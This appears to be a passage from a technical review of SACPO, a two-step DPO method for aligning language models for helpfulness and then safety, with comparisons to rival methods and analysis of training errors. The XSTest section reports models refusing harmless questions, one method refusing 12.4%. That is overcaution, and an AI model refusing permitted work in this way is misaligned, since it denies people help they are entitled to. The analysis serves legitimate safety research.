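With DPO in both steps, the results largely follow the theory. The helpfulness step raises the helpfulness win rate to 0.792 and changes harmlessness little. The safety step then raises harmlessness but lowers helpfulness, and the loss of helpfulness generally grows as the penalty gets smaller. That loss ranges from 6 to 17 percentage points, though Wachi and colleagues call it slight. Three of the four models still score higher than Safe RLHF on both measures. The Safe RLHF model in the table comes from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds,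 which used the same data as SACPO.

The model trained only for safety used a penalty of 0.01, the same as in the strongest safety step (λ = 10), so these two models differ only in whether a helpfulness step came first. Their results are almost the same, at 0.605 and 0.811 without the helpfulness step and 0.627 and 0.793 with it, because safety counts for so much at λ = 10 that the first step makes little visible difference. Training twice has a clearer benefit at the intermediate weights. With a penalty of 0.025, the two-step model is about as harmless as the safety-only model and scores 8 points higher on helpfulness.

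One sample red-team prompt is the claim that the crime rate of the poor is always high. Alpaca-7B largely agrees and lists causes such as a lack of education and jobs. The model trained only for helpfulness also agrees, at greater length. After the safety step, the model still answers but is more careful, responding that the claim is not necessarily true in all cases and then discussing how poverty and crime are related.

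### How precise the results are

Wachi and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points for the models in the table, and take this as evidence that the differences are statistically meaningful. They had GPT-4 judge each response three times to get these figures, so the figures measure the judge's consistency, not how much the results would change with different prompts or a new training run.

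The uncertainty from the choice of prompts is much larger. A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 0.7, this is 4.0 percentage points with 129 prompts and 5.0 with 83.

This matters most for the comparison with Safe RLHF. At a penalty of 0.025, SACPO leads by 8.9 points on helpfulness and 11.3 on harmlessness. If the two models' results were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 6.0 and 6.7 points, so neither lead would be conclusive by itself. Since both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt might be more precise.

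The evidence for the effect of the penalty is stronger. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 raises the harmlessness win rate by 23 points, more than three times the standard error. The drop from 0.805 to 0.793 at the lowest penalty is well within the error, and so is the uneven pattern in helpfulness when KTO comes first.

### The failure of KTO as a safety step

Combining KTO and DPO worked in only one order. Models trained with KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety did about as well as those trained with DPO twice. When KTO came second, the results were poor and got worse as the penalty fell, even though a smaller penalty should let the safety data have more influence. At a penalty of 0.01, the model lost its whole gain in helpfulness and was no more harmless than Alpaca-7B. DPO, starting from the same π_r with the same penalty, reached a harmlessness win rate 34 points higher.

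Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training, but leave the reason to future work. Their results suggest that small penalties could be the problem instead. At a penalty of 0.1, KTO was only moderately worse than DPO as a safety step, and it had also worked for helpfulness. The severe failures came at penalties of 0.025 and below, and they never tried KTO for helpfulness at those values. Their list of training settings also gives no separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had suggested adjusting these for tasks of this kind.

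Safety feedback often comes as yes-or-no labels, so the failure, whatever its cause, removes some of the flexibility that makes separate runs attractive. A developer with such labels can still use DPO by pairing a safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt, but only for prompts that have both.

### Other starting models

Two smaller experiments used different models. In the first, Wachi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. They used its "helpful-base" subset for the first step and its "harmless-base" subset for the second, so this run also tested using a separate dataset for each step. The helpfulness step made the model much less harmless. The safety step then greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness.

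The second experiment used Pythia-6.9B and PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness step again made the model more harmful and the safety step reversed this, but this time the safety step also raised helpfulness slightly. Such a rise can happen even with exact optimization if safer responses also tend to be more helpful. It may also mean that the first step stopped short of its optimum, since its learning rate was a twentieth of the one in the main experiment.

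Neither experiment included Safe RLHF, so the results show that the procedure works on other models of about the same size, but not that it outperforms the joint approach on those models.

### Tests by other researchers

A win rate against Alpaca-7B does not measure how often a model is safe. Two other groups have measured this directly, and both propose competing methods.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, modify Safe RLHF in two ways. They train the cost model only on responses labeled safe or unsafe, because they found the original often flagged harmless responses containing words such as "unethical". They also replace the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty of 20, which applies only when the average cost is over the limit.

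They compared the resulting model with a SACPO model on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. Their cost model rated 922 of the SACPO model's responses (79%) and 919 of their own model's (78%) as safe. Of these safe responses, 783 of the SACPO model's and 827 of their own model's were also helpful. By this measure, the SACPO model gave a safe and helpful response to 67% of the prompts, and their own model did so for 71%.

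The cost model in this test is the one Pandit and colleagues used to train their own model. This should have favored their method, so a near tie on safety is a good result for SACPO. Human evaluators also found little difference in harmlessness. They preferred the response from Pandit and colleagues' model 554 times and SACPO's 509 times, with 109 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On helpfulness, they clearly preferred Pandit and colleagues' model, by 695 to 461.

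Pandit and colleagues also report a much wider margin, with their model ahead on 901 of the 1,172 prompts. They measured this with a combined score that uses their own cost model and the same penalty of 20 as their training, so the human judgments are more informative. Their method also uses far more compute, with a full training cycle taking 232 to 240 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 16 for the two steps of SACPO on eight GPUs.

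Kim and colleagues tested the SACPO model released by its developers on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses. The test fills the gap left by the 2024 evaluation.

| Model | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 14.5% | 0% |
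| DPO for safety only | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The results for SACPO and Safe RLHF are too close to distinguish with this many prompts. SACPO differs more from SafeDPO, the method Kim and colleagues propose, which aims to make every response safe rather than limit average harm. SACPO gave 28 harmful responses and refused 6 harmless questions, while SafeDPO gave no harmful responses and refused 31 harmless questions. Which is better depends on how bad the harmful responses are compared with an unnecessary refusal.

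Du and colleagues also ran a comparison, in which one version of their method was about level with a weight-averaged variant of SACPO.

### Training in a single run

SafeDPO needs only one training run. Its data are pairs of responses compared for helpfulness, with each response also labeled safe or unsafe. Before training, if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method marks the safe one as preferred. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO, with an optional margin that requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe responses. The intended optimum is the helpfulness-aligned model with all unsafe responses removed.

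Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, turn this approach into an argument against methods like SACPO. They regard training in several stages as an ad hoc way to add safety to DPO, and object to the cost and complexity of pipelines with several stages. Their alternative, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), is a family of losses that train for both goals at once. Let s be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The target model is proportional to

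π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − C·s(x, y))/β)

where C is the penalty for an unsafe response. This is the joint optimum from before, with g = −s and λ = C. So if safety is a yes-or-no matter, BSO and SACPO have the same target for any given weight, and the disagreement is about how to reach it.

The simplest BSO loss for a pair, where y_w is the more helpful response and y_l the other, is

loss = −log σ(u + C·(s_w − s_l))

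Here u is the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l. At the optimum, u equals the difference in helpfulness reward minus C·(s_w − s_l). If y_w is unsafe, y_l is safe, the difference in helpfulness reward is 1 and C is 3, then u is −2. Training then raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one, even though annotators found the safe response less helpful. If both responses are safe, the extra term disappears and the loss is the same as in DPO.

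A very large C makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues use a moderate C, swap and discard pairs as SafeDPO does, and give more weight in the loss to pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. Their proof that the optimum is correct applies to the loss on the original data, but they trained with a surrogate for that loss.

They tested BSO against SACPO, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. BSO had the best results for both helpfulness and harmlessness on both models, according to reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. On the Llama model, BSO also had the best results for both qualities when the language model DeepSeek-V4 was the judge. However, they measured both qualities on the same PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and this kind of evaluation can give safer models too much credit for helpfulness.

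The extra training for a second stage is a weak objection to SACPO in particular, because each run took about 20 minutes for the Qwen model and 45 minutes for the Llama model on a single H200 GPU. A developer comparing several weights can reuse the helpfulness-aligned model, so two-step training needs only one more run in total than a single-stage method. Single-stage training also requires tuning. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of C and six values of the setting that controls the extra weight on safety pairs, and both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed when that setting was too high.

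A better argument for a single run is that no error from a first step can carry over into a second. A single run also avoids producing an intermediate model trained only for helpfulness, which in the Llama 2 and Pythia experiments was more harmful than the starting model.

Whether two steps are worthwhile depends mostly on the available data. SafeDPO and BSO need a helpfulness ranking and two safety labels for every pair, while SACPO can use separate datasets for helpfulness and safety, and can add safety to a model whose helpfulness data is unavailable. SafeDPO and BSO also discard pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so the model never learns from them that a rude remark is better than instructions for a weapon. SACPO can teach such degrees of harm because it keeps these pairs, and annotators can still rank one response as safer than the other. A developer who has complete labels and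 wants a strict ban on unsafe responses has less reason to train twice.

### Larger models

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that their results on 7-billion-parameter models don't show whether SACPO works on much larger ones. Later work has done little to answer this, because Nguyen and colleagues used smaller models and Kim and colleagues went up to 13 billion parameters only with SafeDPO. At every size they tried, 95% to 98% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless.

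*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tests two-step DPO on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that was already trained to follow instructions. It uses four preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, and measures both objectives after each step. It trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and studies sequential DPO in general rather than SACPO, so it is at most indirect evidence of how SACPO would behave at a larger scale.

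## What breaks the equivalence in real training

Theorem 1 needs both training runs to reach their exact optimum. Real runs stop early, learn from limited data and train networks that cannot represent every distribution, so the helpfulness step ends at some other model, π_1, instead of π_r. The implicit reward of π_1 is r̂ = β·log(π_1/π_ref). A perfect safety step from there gives a model proportional to

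π_1(y|x)·exp(λ·g(x, y)/β), which is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp((r̂(x, y) + λ·g(x, y))/β)

This is the joint optimum for r̂ instead of r, so every error from the first step stays in the final model as an error in the reward. The second run cannot correct these errors because the safety data contain no information about helpfulness. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect. But if r̂ overrates one response relative to another by 0.1, the odds between the two are wrong by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.1, both before and after the safety step.

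The three-response example from the proof, with β = 1 and λ = 1.195, shows the effect on the threshold of 0.5. Suppose that the first run stops halfway, so that r̂ = 0.5r, or goes too far, so that r̂ = 1.5r. An exact safety step then gives:

| Implicit reward after step one | Harmful, detailed | Safe, useful | Refusal | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 0.152 | 0.604 | 0.244 | 0.908 | 0.696 |
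| r (exact) | 0.250 | 0.602 | 0.148 | 1.102 | 0.500 |
| 1.5r | 0.373 | 0.546 | 0.081 | 1.292 | 0.253 |

The weight that was right for π_r is wrong for the other two models. A developer can fix this error by trying several values of λ, because multiplying the whole reward by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5 and adjusting λ to match. But no value of λ fixes an error that favors some responses over others that are equally safe.

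### Bounds on the effect of errors

Wachi and colleagues prove two theorems about how much such errors can degrade the trained model. They assume that r and g are linear, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of a response's known numerical features. The feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vectors have length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B. The trained model is the exact optimum for the estimated scores r̂ + λ̂ĝ, where λ̂ is the developer's estimate of λ*.

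Each estimate has an uncertainty term. With high probability, r̂ is within u_r(x, y) of the true reward and ĝ is within u_g(x, y) of the true safety score. These terms are large for responses whose features vary little in the training data, and they shrink as relevant data accumulate. The total uncertainty about a response is

Γ = u_r + λ*·u_g + B·|λ* − λ̂|

Theorem 3 concerns safety. If the trained model meets the threshold according to ĝ, its true average safety falls short of b by at most

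E*[u_g·exp(2Γ/β)]

where E* is an average over the responses of the true constrained optimum. Theorem 2 says that the model's helpfulness objective is below that of the true optimum by at most

−λ*b + E*[(u_r + λ̂B)·exp(2Γ/β)] + β·log E*[exp(Γ/β)]

The exponentials come from the exact solution, in which an error of Γ in a score can multiply a response's weight by exp(Γ/β). The proof includes this factor twice, once for the response and once for the normalizing constant, which gives exp(2Γ/β). At β = 0.1, the value Wachi and colleagues used for their helpfulness step, an error of Γ = 0.5 makes exp(2Γ/β) about 22,000, so the bounds are nearly uninformative unless the scores are accurate to well under 0.1.

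Paired data adds another difficulty, because comparisons don't show whether either response is safe. A comparison depends only on the difference between two responses' features, so any part they share cancels out. But u_g measures uncertainty about the safety score of a single response, including the shared part, so it might never shrink to zero, however many pairs annotators label.

A simple check on the theorems is to suppose that all estimates are perfect and that λ̂ = λ*. Then u_r, u_g and Γ are all zero, the trained model is the true optimum, and both bounds ought to be zero. The safety bound is. The helpfulness bound becomes

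−λ*b + λ*B = λ*(B − b)

In the three-response example, B must be at least 2, because the highest reward is 2. The bound is then at least 1.195 × 1.5 ≈ 1.79. The true loss is zero, and the safety constraint lowers the helpfulness objective by only 0.649.

The slack is avoidable and comes from a step that replaces the model's safety score with its largest possible value, B, although the average at the optimum is b. The general inequality behind Theorem 2 also applies to the joint objective, r + λ*g with its penalty, where it gives a smaller bound. The loss in helpfulness is at most this smaller bound plus λ* times the amount by which the model's average safety exceeds b. Both terms are zero when the estimates are perfect.

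Both theorems start from the exact optimum for r̂ + λ̂ĝ, so they would apply unchanged to a method that trained for both goals at once. They also leave out errors caused by a network's limits.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

Suppose that training can adjust only one parameter, θ, so that every available model has the form

π_θ(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(θ·φ(y))

where φ is some fixed property of a response, such as how detailed it is. Let slope_θ(f) be the covariance of a score f with φ, divided by the variance of φ, when the responses come from π_θ. It is the slope of the line that best predicts f from φ. Setting the derivative of each training objective to zero gives:

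- Helpfulness step: β·θ_1 = slope_θ1(r)
- Safety step: β·θ_2 = slope_θ1(r) + λ·slope_θ2(g)
- Joint optimization: β·θ* = slope_θ*(r) + λ·slope_θ*(g)

The last two conditions differ only in the slope of r: the joint method uses the slope at the final model, while the two-step method uses the slope at the end of the first step. The conditions agree in general only if r is linear in φ, since the slope is then the same everywhere; g need not be linear. When r is linear, π_θ1 is also the exact solution for r, and the safety step has the same objective as joint training, as shown earlier.

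For a numerical case, take a risky question with three possible responses: a refusal, a general answer and detailed instructions. Let φ = (−1, 0, 1), r = (0, 2, 2) and g = (1, 0, −1), with equal probabilities under π_ref, β = 1 and λ = 2. The general answer is as helpful as the detailed one, so r is not linear in φ. The slope of g is always −1, and the slope of r works out to

slope_θ(r) = (4 + 2·exp(−θ)) / (4 + exp(θ) + exp(−θ))

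The helpfulness step ends at θ_1 ≈ 0.75. The safety step subtracts λ and ends at θ_2 ≈ −1.25, but the joint optimum is at θ* ≈ −0.75.

| Training | Refusal | General answer | Detailed instructions | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter, joint | 0.590 | 0.279 | 0.132 | 0.820 | 0.458 |
| One parameter, two steps | 0.731 | 0.209 | 0.060 | 0.539 | 0.671 |
| Unlimited model, either method | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 1.063 | 0.405 |

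After the helpfulness step, most of the probability is on the general and detailed answers, which are equally helpful, so giving up detail appears to lose only 0.75 points of reward per unit of φ. The actual loss rises as the safety step moves the model toward refusals, reaching 1.25 at the joint optimum. Because the penalty toward π_θ1 still uses 0.75, the two-step model gives up too much helpfulness and refuses 73% of the time instead of 59%.

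With other rewards, the error could go the other way. A real network's billions of parameters make it far more flexible than this family, but it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. The example proves that a gap can exist, but not how large it is in practice.

### When DPO misses the best available model

The one-parameter example assumed that each step finds the best model in the family, but DPO may not. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the implicit reward to the observed comparisons, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If some model in the family has exactly the right implicit reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise DPO can only approximate that reward, and the result depends on which pairs annotators happened to compare.

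Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, equally likely at the start. Raising a single parameter θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third. The first response's reward is higher by 1, and DPO matches that difference by setting θ to about 1/β, which makes the best response less likely. With β = 10, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Maximizing the reward with a KL penalty would have set θ to about −0.05 instead. DPO would also have made θ negative if most comparisons had been between the first response and the second.

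This failure can occur even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, both of which the example assumes. In SACPO it could happen in either run. A misdirected helpfulness step passes its error to the safety step, and a misdirected safety step could lower average safety. However, Gopalan and colleagues prove their results for large β, which keeps the model close to its reference. SACPO uses β values of 0.1 and below, which allow much larger changes, so the analysis doesn't carry over directly.

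Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express, and a penalty keeps them from interfering with the rest. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. They did not try AuxDPO in a two-step procedure.

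### Safety pairs from other models

Developers usually collect safety comparisons before π_r exists, so the responses come from other models. This does no harm under ideal conditions, where data is unlimited, the network can represent the optimum, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and their comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain. The correct model then minimizes the loss on every pair at once, and the source of the responses changes only how much weight each pair gets in the loss.

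Finite data leave some comparisons out. If the safety pairs in the first three-response example only compare the harmful answer with the refusal, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of those two probabilities at about 1.69 to 1 but does not constrain the probability of the useful answer. The intended model, (0.25, 0.602, 0.148), minimizes this loss, but so does (0.566, 0.100, 0.334), whose average safety is −0.13 instead of 0.5. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalizes.

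Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalize this result in *The Importance of Online Data*. A dataset has global coverage if, for some fixed C, no model under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the distribution that produced the data does. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimum. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only of models within a limited KL divergence of the reference because, unlike DPO, it samples from the model during training and can measure the KL penalty directly. Without global coverage, a DPO-trained model can end up at an infinite KL divergence from its reference, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes that divergence.

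DPO can fail even when coverage is complete. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, every response starts with a probability of one third, but DPO fails because the model is too limited. But a model's limits can also help. Song and colleagues show that when responses share features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data.

For SACPO, poor coverage weakens the penalty toward π_r, which should protect helpfulness. In theory, this penalty applies to every prompt and response, but in the DPO loss it acts only through the pairs in the safety dataset. If those pairs all answer dangerous questions, nothing in the loss directly keeps the model near π_r when someone asks for a recipe. Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), learns preferences from fixed pairs but also uses samples from the model being trained to control the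 KL divergence. It did better than DPO on summarization and general chat.

### A second step that ignores the first objective

SACPO differs from simpler sequential training because it has a penalty, even if imperfect, for moving away from π_r. In the simpler kind, the second loss does not include the first objective. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that such training can fail however long it runs. In their theorem, the first phase is DPO and the second is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given target answers. The second phase starts from the DPO model's weights but has no penalty for moving away from that model.

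The proof constructs a model with one parameter and two conflicting datasets, so that DPO pushes the parameter down and supervised fine-tuning pushes it up. With equal weight on the two losses, their average is lowest at a parameter value of −5. With enough steps in each phase, training in sequence always leaves the parameter at zero or above, where the average loss exceeds its minimum by more than 0.25, so more training does not close the gap. This is a worst case, since the theorem shows only that such datasets exist.

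Fernando and colleagues also compared sequential training with two alternatives on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One minimizes a weighted sum of both losses, and the other, ALRIGHT, randomly chooses one of the losses for each update. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the sequentially trained models' responses to those in a preference dataset 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 82% to 88% for the weighted sum and 86% to 88% for ALRIGHT. Minimizing the sum took up to 58% more time than sequential training, while ALRIGHT took little more.

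These results don't apply directly to SACPO, because its second loss retains the first objective through π_r. Fernando and colleagues still argue that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ. The coverage problem makes this plausible, because a penalty that acts only on safety prompts protects helpfulness only as far as the network generalizes from them. However, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that sequential DPO does not always cause forgetting, with effects on the earlier objective ranging from partial loss to improvement.

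### Preference training that reduces refusals

Sampling the safety pairs from the model itself is an obvious response to poor coverage, but training on those pairs can make the model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried this with two models that already refused most such requests. They generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and labeled refusals as better than answers. When both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used a reward model to rank them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma with 2 billion. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

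An exact solution could not have lowered the total probability of refusing, because every refusal ranked above every answer.

Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement. The DPO loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen while both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to other responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often made both refusals less likely, and answers to the unsafe requests became more likely.

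In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo on a single prompt per run, with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the responses that gained most. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that word. Training on this pair moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may point toward a word with the opposite meaning, such as "Yes".

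Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two responses in a pair are. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from various models caused no displacement. So although pairs from other models are worse for coverage, they can be better for avoiding displacement if the two responses are clearly different.

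This finding qualifies one of SACPO's advantages over SafeDPO and BSO, its ability to also learn from pairs of unsafe responses. Razin and colleagues found that training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals. Wachi and colleagues kept such pairs and still measured large gains in harmlessness, so displacement did not dominate in their experiment. But a developer who samples safety pairs from π_r would get many of this kind, because a model trained only for helpfulness rarely refuses.

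### Good training metrics without safer answers

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the preferred refusals became more likely but the model's behavior stayed the same. Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers tried DPO for safety three times over two generations of the model, and it failed each time. One attempt used existing pairs from a harmful subset of a public dataset, and another used about 28,400 pairs from third parties.

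The most informative attempt used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and good refusals as the preferred ones, with β = 0.1. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, and the average implicit reward of the refusals exceeded that of the harmful answers by 1.03. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests and complied with all four training prompts on which the developers tested it.

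Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's metrics compare two given responses, while a model writing freely chooses one token at a time and may never begin a refusal. Their numbers support this. The refusals reached an average implicit reward of 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means a typical refusal became about exp(8.5) ≈ 4,900 times as likely as before. A particular refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never appear.

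They call the margin of about 1.0 perfect, but an implicit reward gap has no maximum. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.03 corresponds to a 74% chance that the refusal is preferred, while the refusal was always the preferred answer in their data. The loss could have fallen much further, so longer training or a smaller β might have changed the model's behavior. The starting model was also much smaller than Alpaca-7B, on which DPO did work as a safety step, and it had been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than a helpfulness step with DPO. The failures are therefore weak evidence against SACPO itself. They are better evidence that a developer should judge a safety step by the answers the model writes, because a model can reach a high margin and near-perfect accuracy while its answers stay the same.

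Menezes and colleagues eventually made the model safer with supervised fine-tuning on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from roughly 1% to 3% before this training. It also refused 9.2% of 184 requests that it should have answered.

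## Whether the order of the steps matters

If training is exact, training for safety before helpfulness produces the same final model as the reverse order. In practice, the order may affect the result because the second run starts from the model the first run produced, including its errors.

The one-parameter example shows that a limited network is enough to make the order matter. Training for helpfulness first ended at θ ≈ −1.25 instead of the joint optimum's −0.75. Suppose the safety step comes first instead, with the same penalty strength of β/λ = 0.5. The slope of g is always −1, so this step ends at θ = −1/0.5 = −2. The helpfulness step starts there, and its best model satisfies

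θ = −2 + slope_θ(r)

This is the same condition as for joint optimization, so training ends at −0.75, the right answer. Training for safety first works here because g is linear in φ, the only property the model can adjust, so the safety step reaches its exact solution. The helpfulness step cannot reach its own exact solution, and when it comes first, its error carries over into the safety step. If a network can represent one objective better than the other, it is better to train on that objective first, but the theory does not predict which objective that will be.

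### What a fair test requires

A fair test keeps each objective's penalty strength the same in both orders, since otherwise the two orders would have different target models. In both orders, the second run also has to use the model from the first run as its reference.

The comparison should then be between the two final models. Many studies instead measure how much the first objective declines during the second step and call this forgetting, but some decline is intended. In the three-response example, the safety step lowered the average reward from 1.742 to 1.102 and produced exactly the joint optimum.

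If the final models still differ, there are three possible causes:

- **Unmatched penalties.** The two procedures had different targets. The training settings reveal this if the researchers report them.
- **Optimization error.** At least one run ended away from its own optimum, because it stopped early, became unstable or used a network that was too limited. A clear sign is a step that makes the model worse at the objective it is training. An exact step cannot do this, since leaving the model unchanged would keep the average score and incur no penalty.
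- **Interference between datasets.** The second run changes answers to prompts that only the first dataset covers, where the second loss has no pairs to hold the model in place. The second objective then improves normally while the first suffers on unrelated prompts.

### SACPO's reversed runs

Wachi and colleagues used DPO to train four models for safety first and then for helpfulness. They kept the safety penalty at 0.01 and varied the helpfulness penalty.

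| Safety penalty | Helpfulness penalty | Order | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Helpfulness first | 0.627 | 0.793 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Safety first | 0.672 | 0.807 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | Safety first | 0.672 | 0.738 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | Safety first | 0.638 | 0.761 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Safety first | 0.428 | 0.696 |

The paper's results table labels two of the reversed runs 0.05. The second must be the run at 0.1, since the paper lists the settings as 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 and the rows are in ascending order. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because both runs have the same helpfulness win rate and either harmlessness figure would support it.

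Only the first two rows of the table above match on both penalties. They differ by 4.5 percentage points on helpfulness and 1.4 on harmlessness, and the standard error of each difference would be about 6 points if the results were independent. So the only fair comparison in the paper shows no effect of order, though with so few prompts it could have missed an effect of 10 points. Both models are also close to the safety-only model, because at this weight on safety the helpfulness step has little influence whether it comes first or last. Still, a final helpfulness step left harmlessness almost unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that the last step alone determines how the model behaves.

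Readers can easily compare the wrong runs because the paper labels each one by the penalty in its second step. The run labeled 0.05 gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness when helpfulness comes first, but five times the weight when safety comes first.

The model in the last row has a helpfulness win rate of 0.428, which is below the starting model's 0.5 and 18 points below that of the safety-only model from which the helpfulness step began. The weaker penalty lowered helpfulness, although it should have let the helpfulness data raise it further. GPT-4's three rounds of judging this model were also unusually inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for harmlessness, compared with at most 1.5 for any other result in the table.

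No run in the other order used 0.01 for both objectives, so this result cannot show an effect of order. The run with 0.1 for both also weights the two objectives equally, but its penalties are ten times as strong. The last row shows a training failure, probably because the model moved far twice in a row under a very weak penalty. Interference could also have contributed, since the helpfulness data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose questions are mostly risky, while the test used harmless prompts. Training for helpfulness and then for safety, both at 0.01, would show whether the collapse depends on the order.

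Wachi and colleagues similarly conclude that the order makes little difference to performance in general, as their theory predicts, but note that it often changes the size of the gaps between models, most visibly at 0.01. They suggest that the model's limited capacity or optimization error in DPO might be responsible, but say they have no definitive explanation.

### Four kinds of relation between objectives

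The most detailed study of sequential DPO is *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, the Llama 3.1 experiment on four datasets. Each dataset supplied a pair of objectives, which the researchers trained in both orders:

- **Conflict:** helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF. The two subsets share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with opposite labels, so the conflict comes from different kinds of prompts and different standards.
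- **Interacting attributes:** verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with separate ratings for several qualities. More detail can make a response harder to follow.
- **A strong safety signal:** helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer.
- **Compatible objectives:** instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model.

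Every run used β = 0.3 and made one pass through its data. The second run used the model from the first as its reference. The penalties therefore match, and the procedure is the same as SACPO's with λ = 1. The researchers used only one random seed.

They scored each model on held-out pairs with two measures. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, both relative to the original Llama model. The relative accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. Both measures use fixed responses, and the Manacá experiments showed that a good margin does not guarantee good behavior when a model writes its own.

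The effect of the second step on the first objective varies widely across datasets. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness reduced the helpfulness margin by 69%, while training for helpfulness reduced the harmlessness margin by 24%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy barely changed after helpfulness training, going from 95.6% to 95.9%. On UltraFeedback, each objective improved further when the model trained on the other. The researchers conclude that the effect on an earlier preference depends on how the objectives are related, how strong their signals are and which comes first.

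Their numbers support the last factor less. The table below compares the final models, with margins first and accuracies in brackets. The last column is a prediction based on exact DPO, where the changes from successive datasets add up. The final margin on each objective should therefore equal the margin from training on that objective alone plus the side effect of training on the other alone.

| Objective | Trained alone | Trained first | Trained second | Predicted margin |
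|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) | 0.609 (59.7%) | 0.563 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) | 0.283 (57.8%) | 0.223 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.048 (86.1%) | 3.776 (80.1%) | 3.780 (83.9%) | 3.685 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.925 (66.0%) | 0.720 (57.0%) | 1.023 (59.8%) | 0.920 |
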